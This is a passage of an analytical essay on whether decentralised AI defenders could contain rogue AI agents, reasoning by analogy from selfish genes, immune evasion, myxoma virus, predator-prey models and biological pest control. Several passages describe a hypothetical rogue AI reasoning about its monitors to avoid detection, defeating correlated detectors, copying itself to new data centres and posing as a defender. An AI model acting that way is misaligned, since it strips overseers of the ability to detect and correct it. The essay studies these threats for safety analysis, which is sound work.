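Genes within one body are a closer parallel to rivals, because their evolutionary interests can differ. Each gene normally does best when the body reproduces, since its two copies are equally likely to enter an egg or sperm. But Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, describe stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if this harms the organism. In some fruit flies, an element on a male's X chromosome destroys sperm that carry a Y, so he has mostly daughters, who inherit the element.

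In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that the rest of the genome would usually suppress a selfish genetic element. Such an element lowers the fitness of most other genes in the body, which far outnumber it, and selection favours a mutation in any of them that suppresses it. He called this the parliament of genes. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when the argument holds for elements that gain by distorting some trait of the organism.

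In their basic model, an animal with one copy of the selfish element passes it to a share (1 + t)/2 of its offspring instead of the usual half, but has fewer offspring by a fraction c_trait. The element spreads when

t × (1 − c_trait) > c_trait.

If t is 0.5 and c_trait is 0.2, the element reaches 75 per cent of the offspring, and it spreads because 0.4 is greater than 0.2. Suppose a mutation elsewhere in the genome switches the element off, at a cost c_sup to the animal. That suppressor spreads when

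c_sup < c_trait.

If c_sup is 0.01 and every animal already has the element, animals with the suppressor have about 1.24 times as many offspring as the rest (0.99/0.80). The suppressor therefore becomes about 24 per cent more common each generation while it is rare. The element loses its advantage and eventually disappears.

A selfish element can persist if it harms the organism less than suppressing it would. But selection also tends to favour stronger versions because they transmit themselves better, and these often do enough harm that suppressing them benefits the organism. So selfish elements mostly end up either weak or suppressed.

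Suppressors also have to arise by mutation, and in the meantime the distortion continues. Leigh called the genes that would gain from a distortion the cabal. Scott and West show that, when selfish elements appear one at a time and are costly enough to provoke suppression, the long-run average distortion is about

k × θ/(1 − θ) × ρ_D/ρ_S,

where k is the strength of each element, θ the cabal's share of the genome, and ρ_D and ρ_S the rates at which each gene location produces new selfish elements and new suppressors. The human genes that would gain from an excess of daughters make up about 4 per cent of the genome. If the two rates are equal, the average distortion is then about 4 per cent of k. If the cabal held half the genome, it would equal k. The cabal can't exceed half in this model, because Scott and West define the individual's interest as that of the majority.

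Fruit flies provide some support. Suppression is stronger where the sex-ratio elements are stronger, and crosses between species reveal elements that suppressors had hidden. Research on sex-ratio distorters outside this group of fruit-fly cases found that a suppressor can spread through an entire population in about five generations. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) studied 90 fruit-fly strains and credited widespread suppressors with stopping an element that kills rival sperm, although that element gains no advantage from distorting a trait and so falls outside Scott and West's model. However, the majority of genes doesn't always win. *Ancient gene drives* discusses selfish elements that seem to have persisted at stable frequencies, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years.

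### Whether AI systems owned by rivals would meet the conditions

The suppressor's condition is met when the actor itself avoids more harm than it incurs by acting. In a genome, the burden and the benefit easily fall on the same party, because the suppressor shares a body with the selfish element and benefits from every offspring that the body regains. Among rival owners, one that acted would pay alone for protection that they all enjoy. Suppose a rogue agent threatens ten companies with $10 million of damage each, and stopping it costs $20 million. Together they would save a net $80 million, but a company acting alone would lose a net $10 million. If each faced $100 million of damage, acting alone would be worth the money, though every company might still wait for another to do it.

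So rivals would have more reason to stop a catastrophe than a moderate harm, provided they saw it coming. The containment argument is strongest for catastrophes, because almost nobody gains from the collapse of society. Smaller harms might persist, as weak selfish elements do, particularly if an agent made money for its owner or hurt only a competitor.

Suppression inside a cell also places little burden on the organism. In one well-studied fruit fly case, the suppressor destroys the selfish element's RNA before the cell can make any protein from it, and Scott and West think the burden is probably negligible. The suppressor can do this because both genes operate in the same cell. But companies keep their models' internal workings secret from competitors, so a rival's defensive AI would have to judge a rogue AI mainly by its behaviour and fight it from outside.

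The size of the cabal would depend on the market for AI models. If 40 per cent of all running agents were copies of one model with a common flaw, θ/(1 − θ) would be about 0.67, against 0.04 in the human example. The formula describes genes, not software, but in both cases the cabal must be a small minority, and that condition could easily fail if a few models were widely used.

The hardest condition for rivals to meet would be responding in time. Even a suppressor that spreads in about five generations needs the population to survive the distortion in the meantime. In Scott and West's model, a selfish element can reduce the number of offspring but can never destroy the population before a suppressor appears. A rogue agent capable of irreversible harm might cause it before a response could develop.

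The owners of AI systems share some common fate, because a rogue AI would damage the society they live in. Their systems have a stake in that society only to the extent that they act on behalf of people, which a rogue agent has stopped doing.

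## Pathogens and cancers that escape the immune system

A healthy immune system still loses to some infections and cancers. A harmful agent evades a defence when it avoids being recognised or attacked. Evasion takes different forms in sleeping sickness, HIV, ordinary tumours and a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils. Several of these escapes depend on features that normally make the defence work, such as its long memory or its tolerance of the body's own cells.

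### A parasite that keeps changing its coat

*Trypanosoma brucei* is a single-celled parasite that tsetse flies carry between animals and people. It causes sleeping sickness, which is often fatal without treatment. The parasite lives outside the body's cells, in blood and tissue fluid, where antibodies can reach it. About ten million copies of a single protein cover its surface (Mugnier, Stebbins and Papavasiliou, *Masters of Disguise*, 2016), and this coat probably shields the unchanging proteins underneath.

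The body makes antibodies against the coat and usually clears the parasites that carry it within a week of their appearance. By then a few parasites have switched to a different coat, and their descendants multiply until the body makes antibodies against the new one. This process, called antigenic variation, produces repeated waves of parasites and can keep an infection going for months or years.

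The parasite has more than 1,000 coat genes. Only about 400 are complete, but it can combine pieces of others into new coats, so it can keep changing after it has used the complete genes. Estimates of how often it switches range from about one in a million cells per doubling of the population in laboratory cultures to one in a thousand in some animal studies. Even at the lowest rate, 100 million parasites would produce about 100 switched cells each time they doubled. Many new coats fail, but one infection can contain up to 100 different coats at a time.

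The parasites also diversify where the defence is slow. In *Tissue spaces are reservoirs of antigenic diversity for Trypanosoma brucei*, Beaver, Keneskhanova and colleagues (2024) infected 12 mice and compared the coats of parasites in their blood with those in organs, fat and skin. In any one mouse, about 87 per cent of the coats appeared only outside the blood. Parasites with the original coat were gone from the blood by day 10 but survived in the tissues until at least day 14. Mice that could make only a bulky type of antibody, which enters tissue poorly, took longer to clear the parasites and ended up with more kinds of coat. A defence that is slow in a few places can therefore face a much more varied enemy, even if it is strong in most others.

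### A virus that attacks the coordinators

HIV infects T cells that carry the surface protein CD4, including the helper T cells that activate much of the immune response. Killer T cells still restrain the virus. When researchers removed killer T cells from primates with a related infection, the amount of virus in the blood jumped, according to *The Interplay of HIV-1 and Macrophages in Viral Persistence*.

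HIV makes frequent errors when it copies its genes, and some errors change the protein fragments that killer T cells recognise. Viruses with those changes survive and multiply. *Role of Dendritic Cells in Exposing Latent HIV-1 for the Kill* points out that a partial change can be worse for the patient than a complete one, because T cells may still respond to the altered fragment and release inflammatory signals without killing the infected cell. These T cells may also block others that could have killed it.

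HIV can also become dormant. It inserts its genes into the chromosomes of the cells it infects, and some of those cells become resting memory cells, which can survive for years. While they rest, they usually make no viral proteins, so killer T cells have nothing to recognise. Drugs can stop the virus from multiplying, but it returns from these cells if treatment ends.

Researchers disagree about how much of this dormant virus T cells could recognise if it reactivated. Shan (2014), in *Update on HIV reservoirs*, reported that more than 98 per cent of latent viruses carried mutations that let them escape killer T cells. *The HIV-1 latent reservoir is largely sensitive to circulating T cells*, a study of 25 people on long-term treatment, found escape in only 49 of the 151 viral targets that their T cells recognised. The two results are compatible, since a virus can escape the strongest T cell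 response and still be recognised by weaker ones. The timing of treatment also matters. *Recent Insights into the HIV/AIDS Pandemic* reports that known escape mutations were rare in patients who began treatment within three months of infection.

Without treatment, a person with HIV usually loses helper T cells over several years, until the body can no longer control infections that healthy people survive easily. Helper T cells, like the Foxp3 gene, are a weak point in a system that has no central control. AI defenders could have the same weakness if they all relied on one communication network or one source of information about threats.

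### Tumours that begin as the body's own cells

A cancer starts with the host's own cells, and immunologists long disagreed about whether the immune system fights it at all. Burnet and the physician Lewis Thomas thought it did. Osias Stutman's experiments in the 1970s seemed to contradict them, because mice with weakened immunity did not develop more tumours than normal mice. *The Immune System in Cancer Pathogenesis* recounts that the idea revived in the 1990s, when researchers could breed mice that completely lacked adaptive immunity and found that they did get more cancer.

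In 2002 Gavin Dunn, Robert Schreiber and their colleagues combined these findings in a theory called cancer immunoediting, which has three phases. During elimination, immune cells destroy abnormal cells before a tumour is detectable. Any survivors may enter equilibrium, in which T cells stop them from spreading but can't remove them all. *Novel strategies for cancer immunotherapy* reports that this phase may last years or decades, and for some people it may last for life. In the third phase, escape, the immune system can no longer restrain some cells, and these grow into a tumour.

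Immune attack helps produce the cells that escape it, because it kills the most recognisable ones and leaves the rest to multiply. Schreiber's group showed this in 2001 by transplanting tumours into normal mice. Tumours that had first grown in other normal mice kept growing, whereas the recipients rejected about 40 per cent of those that had grown in mice without adaptive immunity. A test that catches most rogue agents could likewise help produce agents that escape it if developers kept copying and modifying whatever passed.

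Tumours escape partly by using the restraints that prevent autoimmune disease. Many carry PD-L1, a surface molecule that switches off T cells, and many attract regulatory T cells, which suppress immune responses. Drugs that block PD-L1 or its receptor have helped many patients, but they can also cause autoimmune side effects. AI systems that police one another would face the same trade-off, because stronger restraints against harming legitimate systems would also give more protection to a rogue agent that began as a legitimate system.

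### A cancer that spreads between animals

A cancer normally dies with the animal in which it began, but a cancer in Tasmanian devils has outlived its first host by decades. The devils, carnivorous marsupials that live wild only on the Australian island of Tasmania, bite each other in fights over food and mates, and a bite can transfer living tumour cells. Researchers first recorded the disease in 1996. Most infected devils die within six to twelve months of the first visible tumour.

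A devil should reject these tumour cells as it would reject a graft from another animal, which can take as little as one or two weeks. The cells probably escape because the tumour has switched off genes it needs to display MHC class I molecules, the markers that show killer T cells what a cell contains. Caldwell, Coleby and colleagues (2018), in *The newly-arisen Devil facial tumour disease 2 (DFT2) reveals a mechanism*, report that an immune signal called interferon gamma can make the markers reappear in laboratory cells, so the tumour has silenced the genes rather than lost them. This is a better explanation than the one biologists first suspected, that devils were too alike genetically to recognise one another's cells as foreign, because *The devil is in the details* notes that devils do reject grafts from other devils.

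A second contagious cancer, discovered in 2014, still displays these markers. Caldwell and colleagues found that its most abundant markers are common among devils, so a new host is less likely to treat them as foreign. One of the six tumours they examined had already lost the main class of markers, which suggests that the second cancer may be evolving in the same direction as the first.

Australian Geographic (2026) reports that the wild Tasmanian devil population has fallen 72 per cent, from 53,000 in 1996 to 15,000 now. The University of Tasmania gives a steeper average decline of about 82 per cent for local populations, some of which have had the disease much longer than others. Its researchers expect the total to level off at about 12,000, and no population they monitor has died out.

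Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *The devil in more detail*, now think devils are unlikely to go extinct, although early models predicted they would. This is partly because infected females often live long enough to breed and some tumours shrink without treatment. At the peak, each infected devil passed the disease to about 3.5 others, and that has since fallen to about one. In simulations based on nearly two decades of field data, devils survived for 50 generations in 77 per cent of runs. Where the disease also survived, devil numbers recovered to only about 60 per cent of the original level.

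### Myxoma virus and Australia's rabbits

The devils' cancer evolved from devil cells, but a pathogen can do even more damage when it arrives from another species. In 1950 Australian scientists released myxoma virus to kill European rabbits, a serious pest. In its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, the virus causes a harmless growth on the skin. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports that in European rabbits it caused a disease that killed up to 99.8 per cent of those infected. The virus apparently died out after the first releases, but in December 1950 it reappeared and spread across much of south-eastern Australia, and some local populations lost every rabbit.

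Within two years, slightly milder strains had largely replaced the original. Researchers measured the change by infecting laboratory rabbits with virus from the field and sorting the strains into grades:

| Grade | Infected rabbits that died | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
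| 5 | under 50% | not measured |

Mosquitoes carry the myxoma virus from sores on a living rabbit's skin. Grade 1 strains, the deadliest, killed the rabbit too quickly to spread well, and its immune system soon suppressed the strain that researchers tested from grade 5, the mildest. Grade 4 spread best in laboratory rabbits, but grade 3 became the most common in the wild, probably because wild rabbits were becoming resistant. A virus had to be deadlier to keep a resistant rabbit infectious for as long.

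Rabbits at Lake Urana in New South Wales developed that resistance quickly. When scientists infected rabbits from successive generations with the same strain, the death rate fell from 90 to 26 per cent in seven generations, according to Kerr and colleagues. The virus also kept changing, and by the 1990s some Australian strains caused a collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits and killed them faster than the original virus had, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*.

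Biologists often use this history to show that a deadly pathogen and its host can adapt to each other. The virus became milder only because dead rabbits stopped infecting mosquitoes. A rogue AI would face a similar limit only if it needed people alive, for example to run the power stations and factories it depended on. The rabbits also recovered only partially, and in the early 1990s their numbers were perhaps 5 per cent of the former level on farmland and 25 per cent on the rangelands.

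The rabbits recovered as far as they did because most of them died and the survivors bred, with females producing four or five litters a year. If a disaster killed 99.8 per cent of eight billion people, the 16 million survivors would need about 620 years to regain the old number at 1 per cent growth a year. This assumes that farming, medicine and government continued well enough to support that growth.

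If the host is human society as a whole, a single rabbit is the closer comparison. Most rabbits' immune systems failed against the original virus, and resistance spread through the offspring of the few that survived. Human civilisation, like the biosphere, has no others of its kind to replace it if its defences fail.

### Blind and deliberate evasion

These pathogens and cancers escape without planning to. Trypanosomes change coats without first detecting the antibodies that would attack them, and Stockdale, Swiderski and colleagues (2008), in *Antigenic Variation in Trypanosoma brucei*, call the switches pre-emptive. HIV's copying errors occur whether or not they help the virus. Natural selection keeps the variants that work, but huge numbers fail, and those failures give the immune system repeated chances to respond. If a change is harmful now, selection also can't favour it for being useful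 later.

A capable AI could reason about the systems that monitor it and anticipate what they would detect. The defenders might then see few or none of the failed attempts that normally warn them of a threat and help them improve. Such an AI could also accept a short-term loss for a later advantage. We can learn little from the natural record about how often a distributed defence would stop such an opponent.

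HIV treatment shows why this difference matters. Doctors combine several drugs because a virus that resists one will probably be vulnerable to another. Suppose one virus in 100,000 resists any given drug. If resistance to each of three drugs arises independently, only about one in 10^15 resists them all. Three independent detectors would give similarly strong protection against an AI that escaped each one only by luck, but much less against an AI that understood all three, because its chances of escaping them would no longer be independent.

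Defenders could reason too, as people did when they worked out how HIV multiplies and designed drugs to block it, which no patient's immune system could do. AI defenders could study how earlier systems had failed, share what they learned and change their methods without waiting for a new generation to evolve. They might also have more computing power than the rogue and better access to the systems they were protecting. But the rogue might need only one important weakness that they had failed to cover.

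Reasoning also takes time. Effective drug combinations for HIV arrived about 15 years after doctors first described AIDS, and millions of people had died by then. The devils still have no working vaccine 30 years after their cancer appeared. Researchers have designed a vaccine that wild devils could eat as bait. The Colossal Foundation, which is helping to fund the work, is setting up a colony of small marsupials for the safety trials that must come before any trial in devils. The devils have lasted this long because the disease spreads and kills slowly enough for many of them to breed.

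### What a high success rate can show

These escapes are arguably exceptions. People clear most infections, often without noticing them, and immune cells probably destroy many cancers before they become tumours. This is good evidence that a defence without central control can handle frequent, ordinary threats. If defensive AI systems were as effective, they might routinely stop the clumsier rogue agents.

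A high success rate is less reassuring when one failure can be fatal. Suppose a defence stops 99.9 per cent of threats and faces 200 independent threats. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. If every escape were fatal, a species of a million animals, with each animal facing these odds, would lose about 180,000 and survive, but a single civilisation would have an 18 per cent chance of being destroyed. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the defence would have to stop about 99.995 per cent of threats.

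The record of cleared infections also comes mostly from pathogens that humans or their ancestors had already encountered, and natural selection had time to adapt immune systems to many of them. Someone who had seen myxoma only in South American forest rabbits would have wrongly expected European rabbits to survive it. The first highly capable rogue AI would also be new to its host, so a success rate against familiar threats could badly overstate the chance of containing it.

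A better argument for optimism is that many infections that escape the immune system progress slowly. Sleeping sickness can last for years, untreated HIV usually takes years to cause AIDS, and a few people control the virus without drugs. A pathogen or rogue AI that evades the first response may still leave time for a better one, if the early damage is survivable.

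## Predators that control prey, and predators that do not

The ecological version of the containment argument assumes that a growing prey population feeds more predators, which then slow its growth. In the 1920s the American scientist Alfred Lotka and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra independently described this feedback in a pair of equations.

### The Lotka-Volterra equations

dN/dt = rN − aNP

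dP/dt = baNP − mP

N is the number of prey and P the number of predators, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those numbers change. The prey's growth rate without predators is r. The attack rate, a, is the share of the prey that one predator kills per unit of time, so predators make aNP kills in that time. The conversion rate, b, is the number of new predators that each kill supports, and m is the predators' death rate.

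Suppose that, per month, r is 0.5, a is 0.01, b is 0.1 and m is 0.2. The prey population is steady when there are P = r/a = 50 predators, and the predator population is steady when there are N = m/(ba) = 200 prey. At these sizes, the prey add 100 animals a month and the predators eat 100, which supports ten new predators to replace the ten that die. The predators limit the prey without eliminating them. If the populations start at other sizes, they cycle around these values, and small cycles take about 20 months.

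The prey's equilibrium doesn't depend on how fast the prey grow. If r doubles to 1, the predators' equilibrium doubles to 100 and the prey's stays at 200. This is useful in a defence, because a faster-growing threat automatically produces a larger force to oppose it. But the 200 prey remain. Society might tolerate 200 rogue agents if each did as much harm as a petty fraudster, but not if any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

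### Volterra's principle

Volterra took up the problem because of puzzling figures from Adriatic fish markets. The biologist Umberto D'Ancona had found that sharks, rays and similar predators made up a larger share of the catch during the First World War, when there was less fishing. At the port of Fiume, their share rose from about 12 per cent in 1914 to 36 per cent in 1918. A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Interspecies Interactions* presents this as the question of why war favours predators.

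Suppose fishing adds 0.1 to the death rate of both species in the example. The predators now need 300 prey to replace their losses, since (0.2 + 0.1)/0.001 = 300, and the prey can sustain only 40 predators, since (0.5 − 0.1)/0.01 = 40. The prey increase by half even though fishing kills them too. When fishing stops, the predators increase and the prey decline. Ecologists call this Volterra's principle, and it also applies to a pesticide that kills both a pest and its natural enemies.

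Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, argued that the Volterra principle does not depend on the simplifications in the original equations, because it appears in several different models of predation. Räz, in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, replied that these are really versions of one general model. If he is right, the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they don't confirm the result independently.

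Some restrictions on AI, such as a limit on copying agents or a rule that shut down a fixed share of them each month, would affect rogue and defensive systems alike. If the defensive systems multiplied only by feeding on rogue ones, such a restriction could leave more rogue systems than before.

However, the owners of AI systems can run 60 defenders whether there are five rogues or five thousand. If the number of defenders is fixed at D, the rogues grow at the rate r − aD. With the numbers used above, 60 defenders give 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the rogues decline by about 10 per cent a month. If a restriction adds 0.1 to the rogues' death rate and the owners replace any defenders it removes, the rogues decline about twice as fast. If the owners can't replace them, the restriction still helps as long as it removes fewer than ten.

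Real restrictions would probably not affect rogues and defenders equally, which is a more serious problem than Volterra's principle. A rogue running on stolen computing power can ignore a limit that law-abiding defenders obey. If the restriction left the rogues untouched and removed more than ten of the 60 defenders, the number of rogues would start to grow. Regulators could exempt defenders, but then a rogue would have a reason to pose as one.

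### Gause's test tubes

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause looked for Lotka and Volterra's cycles in the laboratory. His prey was *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, and his predator was *Didinium nasutum*, another single-celled organism, which needs a fresh *Paramecium* about every three hours.

Gause put five *Paramecium* in a small tube of oat broth and added three *Didinium* two days later. The predators multiplied, ate all the prey and then starved. Both species died out every time he repeated the experiment, including in a large vessel with hundreds of thousands of organisms and when he added the predators at different stages of the prey's growth.

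In the equations, predators multiply more slowly as food runs short. *Didinium* instead keeps dividing into smaller and smaller individuals. When Gause put three normal ones in a liquid without prey, they divided into about seven within a day, and the small ones could still attack.

He then used a broth with sediment at the bottom, where *Paramecium* could shelter and *Didinium* could not follow. After two days, the predators had eaten all the prey in four of 30 tubes, and both species were still alive in the other 26. He examined another 25 tubes after six days and found that the predators had died out in eight, leaving only prey. In such tubes, the surviving *Paramecium* then multiplied unchecked.

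A defence that lives on what it kills can die out after clearing everything it can reach, leaving the hidden survivors unopposed. People could cause the same problem with AI defenders by cutting their budget after a quiet year while a rogue AI still had copies on unmonitored computers. The immune system reduces this danger by keeping memory cells long after an infection has gone.

Gause got repeated cycles only when he added one *Paramecium* and one *Didinium* every third day. He concluded that this outside interference, not predation itself, apparently caused the cycles.

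Later experiments suggest that he generalised too far, because predators and prey can persist without restocking, but only under the right conditions. Luckinbill (1973), in *Coexistence in laboratory populations of Paramecium aurelia and its predator Didinium nasutum*, thickened the liquid with methyl cellulose so that predators and prey met less often. They coexisted for longer, although their numbers swung more and more widely because the predators responded late. In 2019 biologists reported that populations of algae and the tiny animals that ate them went through about 50 cycles, over more than 300 predator generations, in glass vessels with a steady flow of fresh liquid.

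### Huffaker's oranges

In *Experimental studies on predation* (1958), the entomologist Carl Huffaker tested whether the layout of the environment could keep both a predator and its prey alive. The prey was a mite that feeds on oranges, and the predator was another mite that feeds on the first. He placed oranges on trays, often among rubber balls of the same size, and sealed off part of each orange to control how much food it offered.

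In the simplest arrangement, four half-exposed oranges sat close together. The prey population grew once, the predators ate all or nearly all of the prey, and then the predators starved. The same thing happened when Huffaker scattered the oranges among the balls, and even when he used 120 oranges without other changes.

The two species persisted through several cycles in only one arrangement, completing three in eight months. It had 120 oranges, each with a twentieth of its surface exposed, and barriers of petroleum jelly that slowed any mite on foot. Huffaker also put up small wooden posts, from which the prey could drop on silk threads, and used a fan to carry them across the tray, while the predators had to walk. Macmillan's *Populations of consumers and consumed populations fluctuate in regular cycles* explains that the prey kept colonising new oranges just before the predators wiped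 them out on the old ones.

In 1963 Huffaker, Shea and Herman published a sequel under the same main title. They spread the food across three shelves in a cabinet, and this time the mites lasted 490 days, until a disease ended the experiment. When the researchers tripled the food and changed nothing else, the prey supported so many predators that the predators wiped out the prey after the first peak.

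The prey in the long-running trays survived by moving faster than the predators could follow. Ecologists count these trays as successes because both species survived, but as models of containment they are closer to failures. A rogue agent would have the prey's advantage if it could copy itself into a new data centre before the defenders could get permission to enter. Barriers between computer networks help only if they slow the rogue agent more than they slow the defenders.

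Results from farms are more encouraging. Huffaker and Kennett (1956), in *Experimental studies on predation*, studied a predatory mite that attacks the cyclamen mite, a pest of Californian strawberries. The two populations rose and fell together fairly regularly, and they found that the predator kept the pest at levels too low to matter economically. When prey were scarce, the predators could not breed on honeydew, a sugary liquid that some insects excrete, but enough of them survived on it to respond when the pest increased again.

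### Predators that people released on purpose

Classical biological control means taking a natural enemy from a pest's home region and releasing it elsewhere, in the hope of controlling the pest there permanently. Hajek (2016) dates the first formally recorded use to 1888–1889, when the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, was ruining California's orange groves. The US Department of Agriculture sent the entomologist Albert Koebele to Australia, and he shipped back several hundred vedalia beetles, small ladybirds that eat little except this scale. Within about two years the scale was a minor pest.

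The beetles still control the scale insects, because a few beetles survive on the scattered scale insects that remain, and they multiply when their prey does. In the 1940s some growers sprayed DDT, which killed the beetles, and the scale insects came back. The spray harmed the beetles more than the scale insects, so the scale insects rebounded more than Volterra's principle alone would predict.

The cane toad is the best-known failure. In 1935 scientists brought about a hundred of them from Hawaii to Queensland to eat beetles whose grubs damage the roots of sugar cane. The toads made little difference, because the grubs live underground and the adult beetles spend much of their time high in the plants. The toads ate other animals instead, multiplied and spread across northern Australia, and no native species stopped them. Their poison kills many of the animals that try to eat them. Populations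 of large monitor lizards and northern quolls, which are cat-sized marsupial predators, fell steeply in many of the areas the toads reached.

Once the toads had spread, nobody could remove them. Defensive software that copied itself could create the same problem. Programmers have already released computer worms to attack other worms.

Officials in French Polynesia released *Euglandina rosea*, a predatory snail from the south-eastern United States, on Tahiti in 1974 and on Moorea in 1977. They wanted it to control the giant African snail, which damages crops. There is little evidence that it did, but it ate *Partula*, a group of small tree snails found only on Pacific islands. By 1987, all seven of Moorea's *Partula* species had disappeared from the wild. The Society Islands, which include Tahiti and Moorea, once had about 61 species in *Partula*'s family, and by the early 2000s researchers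 could find only about five in the wild. Zoos had saved some of the others and later began returning them to the islands.

In the Lotka-Volterra equations a predator can't exterminate its prey, because its own numbers fall as the prey become rare. This limit didn't apply to *Euglandina*, which had other snails to eat. In the numerical example, prey decline whenever there are more than 50 predators. If other food keeps 60 predators alive, the prey population shrinks by about 10 per cent a month until none are left. By the same arithmetic, 60 AI defenders with a steady budget could eliminate a rogue, or something harmless that they attack by mistake.

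One of the survivors, *Partula hyalina* on Tahiti, has a pale shell that lets it tolerate sunny forest edges, which *Euglandina* avoids. These edges are a refuge from the predator, as the sediment was for Gause's *Paramecium*.

### How often a released enemy works

BIOCAT, a database of insects released to control insect pests, lists 6,158 introductions up to 2010. The released insect established a lasting population in 2,007 of them (32.6 per cent). In 620 (10.1 per cent), it contributed to satisfactory control, meaning that farmers needed other methods only occasionally, in small areas, or not at all. A larger share of the pests, 172 of 588 (29.3 per cent), were eventually controlled in at least one place, because many programmes tried several insect species against the same pest.

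Other counts are similar. Seehausen (2021) examined 780 of the introductions, from Europe and neighbouring regions. About 32 per cent of released insects established there, and 18 per cent had a successful effect on their target. The US National Invasive Species Council's *Addressing the Needs of Classical Biological Control Programs* cites an overall success rate of 14.5 per cent for predators and parasitoids, which are insects whose young develop on or inside a host and kill it. The rate for programmes against invasive plants was 27 per cent.

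The true rates may be lower, because researchers tend to publish successes and some early reports of control have proved too optimistic. But these figures also come from unusually hard cases. Most plant-eating insects never become serious pests, partly because local enemies already keep their numbers low, and biologists look abroad for a new enemy only when the local ones have failed. The rates are therefore a rough guide to how often experts succeed when they pick a defender against a threat that is already out of control, not a measure of how often predators control prey in general.

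Experts can improve at biological control with practice. In the 1990s more than half of the released insects established populations, a much higher share than in the 1950s, probably because researchers had begun to study each insect more closely before releasing it. They could also try again after a failure. If each release had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, seven attempts would give about a 52 per cent chance that at least one worked. Farmers can endure several lost harvests while they search for the right insect, but people facing a dangerous rogue AI might not get seven attempts.

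Reviews have found that insects released against other insects rarely do serious harm to other species. BIOCAT does not cover toads or snails, so its success rates leave out the two disasters described above. The cane toad and *Euglandina* both eat many kinds of prey, whereas the vedalia beetle eats very few. A specialised AI defender would probably also be less likely to attack legitimate systems, but its designers would have to know what kind of rogue AI it would face.

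### Who pays the defenders

Immune cells depend on the body they protect, whereas predators depend on their prey and have no stake in whatever the prey is damaging. The vedalia beetle protects orange trees only because the insects it eats live on them.

A predator eats what it kills, but an AI that shuts down a rogue AI gets nothing unless someone has arranged a reward. An aligned AI that wanted to protect people might do the work anyway, but someone would still have to pay for its electricity and computing power.

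A defender that kept the money or computing power it took from rogues would most closely imitate a predator. It would support itself and grow with the threat. But it would do best if the supply of rogues never ran out, and it would gain from treating harmless agents as rogues.

Bounties create a similar incentive. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid for every rat killed and accepted the tail as proof. Officials then saw live rats without tails, because hunters were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go to breed. Some people were also raising rats for the reward.

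A fixed budget avoids this problem and lets defenders eliminate the rogue population, but the defence no longer grows with the threat. In the example, holding a rogue population steady takes 50 defenders if it grows at 0.5 a month and 100 if it grows at 1. Someone therefore has to estimate in advance how fast a rogue could multiply, and pay for a force that is idle most of the time. Companies could share the cost by contract, but any company that refused to join would still be protected. Governments usually solve that problem with compulsory taxes, which would bring back some of the central control that containment is supposed to make unnecessary.

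## Invasive species that no native species stopped

Species already living in a place may eat a newcomer, compete with it for food and habitat, or infect it. Biotic resistance is the degree to which these residents prevent or limit an invasion. The British ecologist Charles Elton, who popularised the idea in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), thought that communities with many species resist newcomers better than those with few. He pointed out that pests often break out on small islands and in fields of a single crop. If he was right, a rogue agent should have trouble overrunning a world with many kinds of AI.

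### How many newcomers fail

According to the tens rule, which the ecologist Mark Williamson helped formulate in the 1980s, about one in ten introduced species establishes a lasting population, and about one in ten of those becomes invasive, or one in a hundred overall. But Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) point out in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* that the original analysis covered only small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia.

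Broader counts put the share of introduced species that become invasive well above the 1 per cent predicted by the tens rule. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that 79 per cent of introduced mammals established themselves and 63 per cent of those became invasive, or about half of all introduced mammals. For birds the figures were 50 and 34 per cent, or 17 per cent overall. Jeschke and the botanist Petr Pyšek later proposed a figure of 25 per cent for plants and invertebrates, according to *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*.

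Part of the disagreement is over the word "invasive", which some ecologists use for any species that spreads widely and others only for species that do harm. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), written for the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, uses the stricter meaning. It reports more than 37,000 established alien species and evidence of harm from more than 3,500 of them, a little under 10 per cent.

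The records are also biased in both directions. Nobody notices most failed introductions, as *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out, so the true failure rate may be higher. But some species spread only long after they arrive. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* reports that 2,739 of Australia's 26,242 alien plant species, about 10 per cent, count as invasive, and that researchers expect another 5,907 to become weeds, which would raise the share to about 33 per cent.

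An introduced species can also fail even if no native species resists it, because the climate is unsuitable or too few individuals arrived. *Invaders on the Wing*, a review of a book on bird invasions, reports wide agreement that the number of individuals introduced strongly affects success. Suppose each founder has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaving lasting descendants. Ten founders then have an 18 per cent chance of establishing the species, and a hundred have an 87 per cent chance. A rogue agent that starts with a hundred copies would likewise be much harder to stop than one that starts with ten, even against the same defenders.

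### What the residents contribute

Experiments can separate the effect of resident species from the effects of chance and weather. *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (Levine, Adler and Yelenik, 2004) combined the results of many studies of alien plants. Resident competitors and plant-eating animals significantly reduced the chance that an individual invading plant would establish itself, but the analysis found little evidence that they repelled whole invasions. More often, they kept an invader less abundant after it had established itself.

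Whether Elton's claim about diversity holds depends on scale. In small experimental plots, a richer mix of plants usually leaves less room for newcomers. But across whole regions, places with many native plants tend to have many alien ones too, probably because the same soils and climates suit both. Jeschke and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence for six leading ideas about invasions and found weak support for the claim that diverse ecosystems are more resistant.

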